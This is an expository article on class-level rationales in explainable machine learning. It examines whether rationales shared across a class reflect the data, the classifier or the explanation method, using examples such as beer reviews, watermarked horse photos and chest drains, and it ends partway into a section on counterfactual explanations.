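# Whether Rationales Shared Within a Class Reflect the Data or the Classifier

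## Rationales, classifiers and explanations of a whole class

A classifier is a function, usually learned from examples, that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A rationale is the part of one input, such as a few words of a review, that supposedly supports the classifier's decision on it. Since each rationale covers a single decision, people who want to know about a whole class often collect the rationales of many of its members and summarise them in a class-level rationale, which may be a ranked word list, an average heatmap or a handful of clusters.

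The summary is produced from the data by a classifier and an explanation method, and either can introduce a pattern that the data do not contain. The words or molecular fragments in the summary may therefore not be what makes a review favourable or a molecule harmful.

### One review and its rationale

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) includes a review of a beer that the reviewer had expected to be different but found delicious. The reviewer praised "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", noted limited carbonation, enjoyed the caramel in the aroma, and gave five stars for look and four for smell. Suppose a classifier predicts that the reviewer liked the beer's look. The phrase about the colour is the natural rationale, and Lei and colleagues mark that phrase.

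The same review also contains some evidence for the opposite class, since thin carbonation counts, if anything, against the look. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term class-wise rationale for the evidence in a single input that supports a given class, whether or not that class is correct. So this review has a class-wise rationale for "liked the look" (the colour) and another for "disliked the look" (the carbonation). A class-level rationale, despite the similar name, summarises many inputs instead of one.

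X is an input drawn at random, and Y is its class. The data distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of drawing any particular pair of input and class from the population of interest, such as all the beer reviews that people write. Developers cannot observe this distribution directly, so they use a dataset, a finite sample that they hope comes from it. They fit the classifier to one part, the training data, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test data, which can expose patterns that held in the training examples only by chance. 20Newsgroups, a widely used collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups, has 11,314 training documents and 7,532 test documents from a different period.

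Chang and colleagues use P(X, Y) to define what it means for a word to go with a class, in a simplified setting where a text is the set of words in it and Xᵢ = 1 if word i is present. Word i belongs to class 1 if P(Xᵢ = 1 | Y = 1) is greater than P(Xᵢ = 1 | Y = 0). For example, if "ruby" appeared in 6% of the reviews that praise the look and 2% of the rest, it would belong to the class of reviews that praise the look, regardless of how any classifier used it. A class regularity is a pattern of this kind. It is associated with the class label in the data, on examples that were not used to find it, and its definition does not refer to any particular classifier.

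### Two ways to obtain a rationale

In their 2021 survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues distinguish post-hoc methods, which explain a classifier after it has been trained, from joint methods, which train the classifier together with the component that explains it.

Post-hoc methods usually yield a feature attribution, a score for each input feature that states how much it contributed to the output. Three of them recur in work on class-level rationales:

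- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) by Bach, Binder and colleagues, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until all of it rests on the input features.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, moves the input in a straight line from an empty baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value and accumulates each feature's effect on the output along the way.
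- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) by Lundberg and Lee, reveals the features one at a time and averages, over all possible orders, the change in the expected output that each feature brings.

Each method divides up a fixed total, which for Integrated Gradients is the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Two methods can still divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to the input. Averaging over orders credits each number with one half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either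 answer. The function is the same in both cases, so it is useful to distinguish the explanation method from the classifier it explains. Scores become a rationale only once somebody chooses a cut-off and keeps, say, the five highest-scoring words.

The joint approach builds the rationale into the model. In the design of Lei and colleagues a selector (their "generator") reads the whole text and produces a mask, a string of ones and zeros in which zₜ = 1 means that word t stays. A predictor (their "encoder") then sees only the words that stay. Training minimises

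(prediction error)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where the second term favours short rationales and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. On the beer reviews it kept about 14% of the words when predicting the rating for appearance, and 96% of those fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. A model that used attention weights to choose words managed 81%, and a linear classifier 38%.

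This design is attractive because the predictor cannot have relied on words it never received. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) objects that this only moves the problem to the selector, which is also a neural network and whose choice of words is as hard to explain as any other network's decision. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes the selector and predictor as players in a cooperative game whose shared goal is accuracy, which is different from explaining the class to a human reader.

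### From single decisions to a class

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, used a very simple method to move from explaining single documents to explaining whole classes. They trained two classifiers on 20Newsgroups. For each of several newsgroups, they ran layer-wise relevance propagation on every test document, sorted all the words by score and kept the top twenty. They proposed using such a list to find words that represent the category and to detect biases in the dataset or faults in the classifier.

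The lists for their linear classifier show why one has to ask whether they reflect the data or the classifier. The top words for the space group included "pat" and "henry". The training data contain "henry" 201 times, 79% of them in the space group, presumably because someone named Henry posted there often. The top words for medicine included "she" because of a single test document that contains it eighteen times.

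Other methods summarise a class by averaging scores or clustering rationales. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) averaged the Integrated Gradients scores for each word within each of eight genres of web text. The top words for interactive discussion were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". They hoped the method would offer linguistic insight as well as help with debugging.

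Debugging is perhaps the most common motive. A photograph classifier may have learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark, which appears on roughly a fifth of the training images of horses in the PASCAL VOC dataset. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that someone who looks through a few heatmaps can easily miss this, and nobody has time to look through all of them. They instead average the scores within named parts of the image. In a controlled test with added watermarks, the score was 0.0135 for "watermark" and 0.0051 for "mane".

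Auditors are also interested in how a model predicts whole classes, because suspicions of unfairness usually concern whole classes. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) observes that rationales for single instances do not explain this. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) checks whether a text classifier's predictions deserve trust. It averages each word's importance over the correct predictions for a class and takes the average to indicate the correlation between the word and the class.

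Scientists also want to learn about the world from a classifier that has learned its patterns. Lundberg and Lee write that one benefit of interpreting a model is that it "supports understanding of the process being modeled". In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025), the rationales for molecules that cause mutations contain repeated NH2 and NO2 groups, while those for the other molecules have no particular pattern. A chemist would like to take this as evidence of what makes a molecule cause mutations.

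These uses overlap, and so do the claims made with them. *GNNXEMPLAR* (2025), by Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, describes a global explanation as a statement of the conditions under which a graph neural network (a classifier for networks of linked items) assigns an input to a class, which is a claim about the classifier. In *Extending XReason*, a study of network attack detection, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) pooled the important features of all the training examples that their model assigned to a class. They write that the result helps to identify "the common characteristics that define each class". This seems to be a claim about the attacks themselves, even though the pooled examples were selected using the model's own predictions.

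Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of both readings. They trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, then used Integrated Gradients to look for new rules. They accepted one finding as a rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer, but called another, that "charles" signals a yes/no answer, an undesirable correlation. Both findings came from the same network and explanation method, and the researchers used their knowledge of English to tell them apart. A scientist hoping to discover something new has no comparable knowledge to rely on.

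### The argument in five premises

Suppose someone trains an accurate classifier on beer reviews, gathers the rationales for "liked the look", and finds that phrases about colour recur. To conclude that praise of colour is a regular feature of the class, they need an argument like the following.

1. Each rationale shows what the classifier used to reach its decision.
2. The rationales within the class resemble one another more than chance would produce.
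3. The resemblance was not created by selecting the rationales with the class in view.
4. What the classifier uses carries information about the class.
5. The result does not depend on which accurate classifier happened to be trained.

Therefore, the shared rationale is a regularity of the class.

People seldom write the argument out, and most of the works above rely on only part of it. Its premises concern the explanation method, the classifier and the data. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly distinguished artefacts of the data, the network and the method. They turned to axioms because no empirical evaluation of attribution methods they could think of could tell a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from a side effect of altering the data.

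Premises 1 to 3 concern the explanation method, including how someone chose the rationales. If the colour phrases recur only because the method tends to highlight them, premise 1 fails and the recurrence is not evidence about the classifier, let alone about beer. This is a real concern because the main finding of *Feature salience* (2026) is that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is about the task.

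Premise 2 is about the rationales as a set, and it needs a comparison because any two beer reviews share many words. Some authors treat resemblance between rationales as good in itself. *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023), in a chapter on detecting faked biometric samples, describes similar explanations for samples of the same class as expected and as a sign that the model behaves coherently. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this similarity by computing the mean cosine similarity of the SHAP scores for pairs of texts with the same label (1 if the scores point in the same direction, 0 if they have nothing in common). They concede that this measure "inherits explainer noise".

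*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) requires the converse, which is easy to confuse with this requirement, that inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction. A classifier could satisfy this perfectly if every review had a different rationale, but then the reviews in a class would share no rationale.

A case that Chang and colleagues describe best shows why premise 3 needs separate mention. A selector that has inferred the class from the full text could keep only a comma from every review of one class and only a full stop from every review of the other. The predictor would then use the punctuation mark, and the rationales within each class would be identical. But commas are no more typical of one class than of the other, so the pattern would come only from the selector.

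The data enter the argument at premise 4. An accurate classifier must be using something informative, but not everything it uses has to be informative, and the "she" in the medical list shows how little a high score may mean. Checking the premise requires a fresh sample from P(X, Y).

That leaves the classifier, the subject of premise 5. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes the Rashomon effect, in which different models can make the same prediction through entirely different internal reasoning. The two newsgroup classifiers of Arras and colleagues classified 80.10% and 80.19% of the test documents correctly. The names "pat" and "henry" stood out in the linear model's word list, while the neural network gave its highest scores to words whose meaning fitted the topic.

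Not everyone needs all five premises. An engineer hunting for a bug wants to know what this classifier does, and the first three are enough for that. Finding "henry" is a useful discovery for the engineer, even if they learn nothing about space from it. A chemist who reads NO2 groups as a cause of mutation needs the other two premises and a good deal of chemistry, because even a real association in the data does not establish causation.

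## What it means for the members of a class to share a rationale

Premise 2 of the argument was that the rationales within a class resemble one another more than they would by chance. Rationales can resemble one another in several ways, and a class may show one of these without the others. A toy classifier in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows most of them. It chooses an outing for a friend from two features, the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. In every other case it chooses the cinema.

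Three of the nine possible inputs lead to the beach, and heat is the entire reason in each. This is the strongest sense of "shared", in which one element is common to all members.

The mountain class has two members, mild with climbing and freezing with skiing. Neither half of a pair is enough to decide the class, so each rationale is the full pair, and the two pairs have nothing in common. A shared rationale for this class can therefore only mean that its rationales fall into a few distinct clusters.

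The cinema class has four members, which form a chain: freezing with climbing, freezing with reading, mild with reading, mild with skiing. Each shares a feature with its neighbours, but the two ends share none, so no feature is common to all four. Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern family resemblance. His example in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is games. Board games resemble card games and card games resemble ball games, yet he found nothing that all games have in common. Taxonomists have a related notion, the polythetic class, in which each member has many of the characteristics on some list but no particular one is required.

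The remaining claim is that the rationales are similar on average. This is the easiest claim to check because it requires only one number, but very different patterns can produce the same number. Developers can also deliberately increase this similarity. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) proposes a training method for image classifiers that must work in unfamiliar environments. The method records in a "rationale matrix" how much each element contributes to a decision, and pushes each example's matrix towards the average for its class. In classifiers trained this way, high similarity within a class is partly a result of the training objective.

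### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that each rationale is a set of words. The Jaccard overlap of two rationales R and S is the number of words they have in common divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(R, S) = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|

J is 1 for identical rationales and 0 for rationales with no word in common. Within-class similarity is the mean of J over all pairs of documents in the class. Between-class similarity is the mean of J over all pairs with one document from the class and one from another class. If within-class similarity is no larger than between-class similarity, what the rationales have in common is not specific to the class.

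Suppose a class has 100 documents whose rationales contain only the words a, b, c and d. In case A, 50 documents have the rationale {a, b} and 50 have {c, d}. In case B, 25 documents each have {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, a}. Case A has two clusters, like the mountain. Case B forms a chain, like the cinema, but the chain closes into a ring.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents whose rationale contains a given word | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
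| Pairs with identical rationales | 2,450 | 1,200 |
| Pairs with one word in common | 0 | 2,500 |
| Pairs with no word in common | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Every word has a frequency of 0.5 in both cases, so a ranked word list can't distinguish them. Such a list could be identical across classifiers and still not show which words occur together.

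Mean cosine similarity, which Sakib and colleagues apply to SHAP scores, is no better here. If each rationale has two words, and a word scores 1 when it is in the rationale and 0 when it is not, the cosine of two rationales is the number of words they share divided by two. The total number of shared words over all pairs depends only on how many documents contain each word. The 50 documents with a, for example, form 1,225 pairs that share a, however the other words are arranged. The mean cosine therefore contains no more information than the ranked list.

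Jaccard overlap separates the cases, but only because it scores partial matches lower than cosine does. For example, the rationales {a, b} and {b, c} share one of three distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/3, while their cosine is 1/2. The difference between 0.49 and 0.41 is also small and could arise in many other ways, such as from a few stray words added to the rationales in case A. The counts of pairs in the table are more useful than either average. In case A, two rationales are either identical or unrelated, while in case B, half of all pairs partly overlap.

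Whether a within-class similarity of 0.49 is high depends on the other classes. A sensible baseline comes from randomly reassigning the class labels, while keeping the rationales and the number of documents per class the same, and recalculating the within-class similarity. Repeating this many times gives the range of values that chance alone would produce.

Suppose the dataset has one other class of 100 documents, half with the rationale {e, f} and half with {g, h}. Between-class similarity is 0, and nearly all shuffles of the labels give a within-class similarity between 0.24 and 0.26, so the 0.49 in case A is far above chance. But if the other class also has 50 documents with {a, b} and 50 with {c, d}, the shuffles average 0.50, so the 0.49 is not evidence of anything specific to the class.

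The shuffle takes the rationales as given, so the selector that encodes the class in a punctuation mark would pass easily, because its marks correspond to the true labels but not to random ones. The test therefore bears on premise 2 but not on premise 3.

Some classes have no rationales to compare. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes WikiAttack, a dataset in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. They had nothing to highlight in texts without an attack, so the evidence that members of that class share is the absence of highlighted words. The Jaccard overlap of two empty sets is 0 divided by 0. By convention, it can be set to 1, meaning the class shares its rationale perfectly, or to 0, meaning it shares nothing, but neither value is informative.

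### Unions and averages

The simplest way to combine the rationales of a class is to pool all their features, as Jemaa and colleagues do. Their program extends XReason, a tool that uses a logic solver to explain classifiers built from decision trees. The solver finds a minimal set of features responsible for each prediction of a class, and the program takes the union of these sets. It then collects the values that each feature had in the pooled examples and clusters them to find an interval of typical values. The explanation of a class is a list of these features with an interval for each.

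The union is {a, b, c, d} in both case A and case B. It discards even the frequencies that a ranked word list would keep, because one odd example is enough to put a feature on the list. This matters in the application, which had 20,655 training examples and only 18 features, because the list for each class could easily end up containing most of the features.

Jemaa and colleagues use the lists to catch inputs that an attacker has manipulated. They explain the prediction for a new input and count the features in the explanation that are either missing from the list for the predicted class or outside their interval. This check flagged 1,731 of 2,821 manipulated inputs that had changed the model's prediction, or 61%. But it treats each feature separately, so a document with the rationale {a, c} would not be flagged in either case, even though no member of the class has that rationale. To describe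 what the members share, a list would have to include which features occur together.

Averaging heatmaps preserves frequencies but loses other information. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of ships. The best evidence for a ship is the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. Because these parts appear in different places from one picture to the next, the average heatmap is brightest at the centre of the image. The average is accurate, but its brightest region doesn't correspond to any particular part of a ship.

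Hinns and Martens avoid this problem by averaging over named parts. A segmentation model first outlines the parts of each image, such as the eyes or ears of a dog. They score each part by averaging the heatmap over its pixels and then taking the absolute value, so a part whose positive and negative values cancel out gets a low score. They can then combine the scores across images in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a part's scores over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing part as zero.

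The choice between relative and absolute scores makes a large difference for rare features. If a watermark scores 0.01 in 20 out of 100 images and is absent from the rest, its relative score, averaged over the images that contain it, is 0.01, and its absolute score, averaged over the whole class, is 0.002. One needs both to distinguish a strong but rare influence from a weak but common one, so Hinns and Martens print the number of images next to the relative ranks.

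Neither score shows which parts appear together. If every word in a rationale counts as 1, each of the four words has a relative score of 1 and an absolute score of 0.5 in both case A and case B. The parts also need names in advance, so a pattern that nobody thought to name gets no score. For the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class and then edited the lists by hand. The eyes scored highest for chihuahuas, which seems reasonable.

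### Clusters of rationales

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed a method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, to find groups of heatmaps without naming anything beforehand. It has four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape, which makes the comparison faster and statistically easier.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the heatmaps as the nodes of a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and looks for groups that have strong links inside and weak links to the outside.
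4. Use the eigenvalues of the network to decide which clusters deserve attention. These are numbers that one can calculate from the matrix of links. A network that consists of k unconnected pieces has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and if there are a few weak links between the pieces, k eigenvalues are still close to zero. A large jump after the first k eigenvalues, an eigengap, therefore suggests k well-separated clusters.

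An optional fifth step draws the heatmaps as points in a plane so that people can see the groups.

If we apply the fourth step to the hundred documents, using Jaccard overlap as the strength of the link between two documents, the eigenvalues in case A are 0, 0 and then 1 for all the rest, with a clear jump after the second. In case B they are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1. The two biggest jumps, after the first and third eigenvalues, are equally large, so there is no natural number of clusters. SpRAy therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the word list and the cosine average fail to do.

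SpRAy produced four clusters when applied to an older type of image classifier and the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC. The heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two clusters highlighted a photographer's watermark, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. For a neural network on the same dataset, SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane images in which the evidence was the padding added to make the pictures square, usually a strip of plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this cluster when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

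Hinns and Martens explain that one watermark produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, so the position of the evidence matters more than what it depicts. They expect that a watermark whose position varied between images would produce a separate cluster for every position. In their test, they put watermarks in random corners, and the segment table still had a single row for all of them. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on how one measures distance, and someone has to look at the clusters to see which belong together. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, observe that the original procedure still takes considerable manual work, and that its early uses involved only hundreds of samples at a time. They extended it to datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of images. They add that whether a cluster reflects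 a legitimate feature or an artefact often depends on what one expects of the model and on expert knowledge.

Another weakness of clustering heatmaps is that a bright region may not be enough for the decision by itself. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) clusters rationales that are sufficient by construction. Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to the class for the input x, and let τ be the threshold, say 0.7, that f must reach for the decision. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of features such that f still reaches τ when every feature outside S is replaced by an uninformative value, usually that feature's average in the data.

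Checking every possible subset would take too long, so they use a procedure of backward selection:

1. Start with the complete input. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and mask the one whose removal lowers f the least. Continue until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop as soon as f reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
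3. Mask this subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other features, until what remains is too little to reach τ.

The first step keeps masking features after f drops below τ because f can recover later. Stopping early would be quicker, but it would then leave too many features in the subset. Working backwards also tests each feature alongside the remaining ones, so it can find two words that matter only as a pair, which is an advantage over building the subset up from nothing. The result may not be the smallest sufficient subset, but Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature in it brings f below τ.

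Because of the third step, one input can have several rationales. In a review of a barley wine, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets of words, each enough for the classifier to predict a good aroma. This complicates comparing two documents by their rationales. Case A could arise because half of the documents contain a and b and the other half c and d. It could also arise because all hundred documents contain all four words, either pair is enough for the classifier, and somebody kept only the higher-scoring pair for each document. The documents would then be alike in every relevant respect, and the two clusters would appear only because one rationale was kept per document. Carter and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping the whole collection of rationales for each document.

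Sometimes no subset is needed, because an input of only average values already reaches τ. The class is then a kind of default, and nothing in particular about the input is responsible for the decision. Such a class resembles the class of texts without a personal attack.

Carter and colleagues found the clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points into one cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them. For images of the handwritten digit 4, they obtained eight clusters of subsets, one of which consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that occurs in no other digit. For beer reviews with a positive prediction for aroma, one cluster contained general praise such as "amazing" and "wonderful", another tropical fruit ("grapefruit", "mango", "pineapple") and a third "creme brulee". Unsurprisingly, these clusters have no word in common. A list of clusters seems a much better description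 of the class than a ranked list of words, which would mix words from different clusters.

They also tried the method on DNA, with classifiers that predict whether a protein will bind to a sequence. For one protein, they found two clusters that captured different aspects of the motif (the short pattern of DNA letters) that biologists already knew the protein binds to. As with the watermark, both clusters came from a single regularity. This happens because rationales are minimal subsets, so they leave out any part of the motif that isn't needed for the classifier's prediction.

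Chains are harder to deal with. In DBSCAN, the user sets the maximum distance at which two points count as neighbours. The distance between two rationales is 1 minus their Jaccard overlap, so {a, b} and {b, c} are 2/3 apart. In case B, any setting below 2/3 gives four clusters, one for each distinct rationale. Any setting from 2/3 up to 1 gives a single cluster of all hundred documents, even though some have {a, b} and others have {c, d}, which share nothing. In case A, every setting below 1 gives two clusters. If the number of clusters changes this much with the setting, the class probably holds together by family resemblance, and counting its clusters is probably the wrong way to describe it.

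### Reasons defined over the whole class

One can also define a reason for a whole class directly, without first collecting rationales and looking for what they share. Amgoud and Cooper define a global necessary reason as a non-empty set of feature values that every possible input must contain in full for the classifier to assign it to the class. This is the strictest form of common element. In the outings example, "hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach, while the mountain and the cinema have none.

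Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can fix this defect without giving up one of four desirable properties: every input gets an explanation, no explanation is empty, each explanation consists of features that the input actually has, and all inputs in the same class get the same explanation. For example, an explanation shared by the mountain's two members would have to be part of both "mild, climbing" and "freezing, skiing", but only the empty set is part of both. A method that produces one rationale for the mountain must therefore give up one of the other properties, perhaps by including features that some members lack, as a union does.

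The members of a class always share something similar to a reason if it is stated negatively. Amgoud and Cooper call a set of feature values a global sufficient reason against a class if its presence guarantees that the classifier will choose another class. "Hot" is such a reason against the mountain, and so is "reading", so neither member of the mountain class has a hot day or a friend who prefers to read. But the negative description is longer. The beach has a single necessary reason but eight sufficient reasons against it, six of which are complete descriptions of inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes.

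The definition of a necessary reason is very strict in practice because it covers every combination of feature values, including those that will never occur. For photographs, these include images of random noise. If the classifier labels just one such image "horse", that could rule out a feature that every real photograph of a horse has. The definition also refers only to the classifier and its possible inputs, not to the data distribution, so even an element common to every input the classifier assigns to a class would be a fact about the classifier.

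Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, allow for exceptions and use a probability distribution over inputs. They look for one small set K of features for the entire classifier. The score of K is the probability that the classifier assigns the same class to two inputs, the first drawn at random and the second drawn at random from those that agree with the first on the features in K. If all nine inputs in the outings example are equally likely, the temperature alone scores 0.70 and the favourite activity alone scores 0.41.

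This is another sense of sharing, since K contains features without their values. Heat leads to the beach and frost may lead to the mountain, but temperature matters in both cases. K summarizes well what a classifier depends on overall, but it cannot serve as the rationale of one class because it is the same for every class. Koriche and Bounia's method also assumes that the features are independent, which is seldom true of words in a text or neighbouring pixels.

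### Classes made of subclasses

So far it has been unclear how many groups a real class should contain, so there was no way to check a count. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) devised a test in which the experimenter knows the number. They started with datasets that have several classes, including CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog, automobile and airplane. They randomly assigned each original class to one of two new classes, A and B, and trained a classifier to tell A from B. The original classes became subclasses of A and B, and the classifier never received their labels.

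The method in this study justifies a prediction with the training example most similar to the input, rather than with a set of features. An explanation passes the identical subclass test if that example comes from the same original class as the input. If class A contains both cats and frogs, for instance, the explanation for a cat must be another cat. The best measure of similarity was the cosine between gradients (the directions in which each example would push the classifier's parameters during training). On average over the experiments, it retrieved an example from the right subclass 75% of the time. In a separate test with the ordinary classes, it retrieved an example from the right class 99.6% of the time. The corresponding figures for the dot product of the network's last hidden layers were only 28% and 58%. Preliminary experiments by Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the classifiers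 capture the subclasses, so the poor results are due to the measures of similarity.

Subclasses are assigned to classes at random, so the members of class A, which may include both cats and airplanes, have no common nature. Their shared rationale could be a list with a separate rationale for each subclass, which clustering should recover. It could also be that no member of A belongs to any subclass in B.

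Some features may also be more common in A than in B. If the draw puts both automobiles and trucks into A, wheels may well appear more often there. By the definition of Chang and colleagues, wheels would then belong to class A. The same would hold for new photographs under the same assignment, so wheels would be a real regularity of the class. But wheels are irrelevant to the cats in A, and a different draw would have put them elsewhere. A feature can therefore be a real regularity of a class without being what makes something a member.

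The result would be different for a natural grouping. Hanawa and colleagues mention that some people might accept a frog as an explanation of why a cat is an animal, since both have eyes. They chose random classes to exclude this kind of relationship. Most classes people care about presumably fall in between, with subclasses that share some features and differ in many others.

Even an ordinary class can contain subclasses with unequal influence. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, studied this in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They divided the test images of each class into five clusters according to the network's internal features. They then arranged four images from two clusters of the same class in a two-by-two mosaic and computed a heatmap for the whole mosaic. A cluster's dominance is its share of the total score, averaged over 25 mosaics.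 A value of 0.5 means neither cluster dominates.

Babies photographed from the front dominated babies seen from the side, who dominated babies lying further away in bed. Colourful trains seen from the side dominated dark trains seen from the front. Across the classes, the least dominant clusters tended to have few counterparts in the training data. If the heatmaps of separate images differ in strength in the same way, an average heatmap for "baby" will be weighted towards the kinds of babies common in the training data, so the rationale would look like that of the whole class but mostly describe one part of it.

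In medicine, the subclasses can be the most important thing about a class, and they are often unlabelled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Many chest X-rays with this label show patients who already have a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. The classifier recognised the condition much better in these patients than in untreated ones. Ink markings on photographs of skin lesions, which Hinns and Martens mention as something to check for, could divide a diagnosis into subclasses in the same way.

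A ranked list or an average for pneumothorax might well put the drain near the top. Clustering the rationales could separate the patients with a drain from those without, if the group without is large enough to form its own cluster. A diagnosis would be most useful for the patients without a drain, because those with one have evidently already been diagnosed.

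## What makes a shared rationale a real regularity or an artefact

A chest drain is a good sign that an X-ray belongs to the class "pneumothorax", probably in most hospitals, because a drain is the usual treatment. It is therefore a real regularity of the class if that only means a feature that predicts the class, but not if the feature must be part of the condition itself.

### A ladder of claims

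Let T be the event that an input contains some pattern, such as a drain or the word "ruby", and let Y be the class of the input. One can make four claims about T, each stronger than the one before:

1. T and Y are associated in the training sample.
2. They are also associated on held-out data from the same source.
3. They are also associated in data from other sources.
4. They are associated in all of these because T is part of what makes something a member of the class.

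Words can be associated with a class in the training sample by chance. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, and 1,000 rare words unrelated to the class each occur in five training reviews. The chance that all five reviews with a given word belong to the same class is 1 in 16, so about 60 of these words will occur in only one class.

Held-out data expose most of these coincidences. An association will generally reappear there only if it is a property of the distribution that the dataset comes from:

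P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y)

In words, learning that an input contains the pattern changes the probability of its class. For example, if half of all reviews praise the look, the earlier figures for "ruby" (6% and 2%) mean that 75% of reviews containing the word praise the look. With two classes, the formula is equivalent to Chang and colleagues' definition, so a class regularity is a pattern for which it holds.

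T has to refer to the input, not the rationale. Otherwise the formula would hold for the comma that the selector in the earlier example uses to encode the class. The formula doesn't hold for every feature that a good classifier uses, since a suppressor helps only in combination with another feature.

For a regularity to extend to data from other sources, the same formula has to hold under several distributions, with the association in the same direction each time. Sources can differ by degrees, even within one dataset. The test documents in 20Newsgroups come from a different period than the training documents, so "henry" could lose its association with the space group because the Henry who posted there stopped.

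The drain probably passes this test too, and adding more hospitals would not change that. The strongest claim is still false, because the label refers to the air around the lung. If someone drew a drain on the X-ray of a healthy chest, the image would contain the pattern, but the patient's lungs would still be fine. Finding this out takes either medical knowledge or an experiment that changes T and nothing else. For many classes, few of the patterns in a rationale could satisfy the strongest claim. The word "ruby" doesn't make anyone like the look of a beer, and in the random classes of Hanawa and colleagues, a photograph belongs to a class only because it was randomly assigned there.

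### Where artefacts fall on the ladder

The watermark on the horse photographs is a dataset artefact. A classifier that relies on it would presumably do well on held-out images from the same collection, which have the same watermark, and fail on horse photographs by other photographers.

A classifier artefact is a shared rationale that matches no association in the data. It may not match one even in the training sample, because a classifier has to assign a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything it was trained on.

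An explanation artefact has no fixed place on the ladder. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) discusses a study that compared heatmaps for trained networks with heatmaps for networks of the same design with random parameters. Most explanation methods produced strikingly similar heatmaps for both. Suppose all the heatmaps for "horse" trace the animal's outline, and would do so even for an untrained network. The shared outline then comes from the explanation method. Horses do have a characteristic outline, so all four claims about it could still be true, but the heatmaps would not be evidence for any of them.

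### Explanations with no example behind them

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to recognise explanations that are due to the classifier. They studied counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to receive a different prediction. Each explanation uses a counterfactual example, an artificial input close to the original that the classifier assigns to another class. The features that differ between the two inputs serve as a rationale for the other class.

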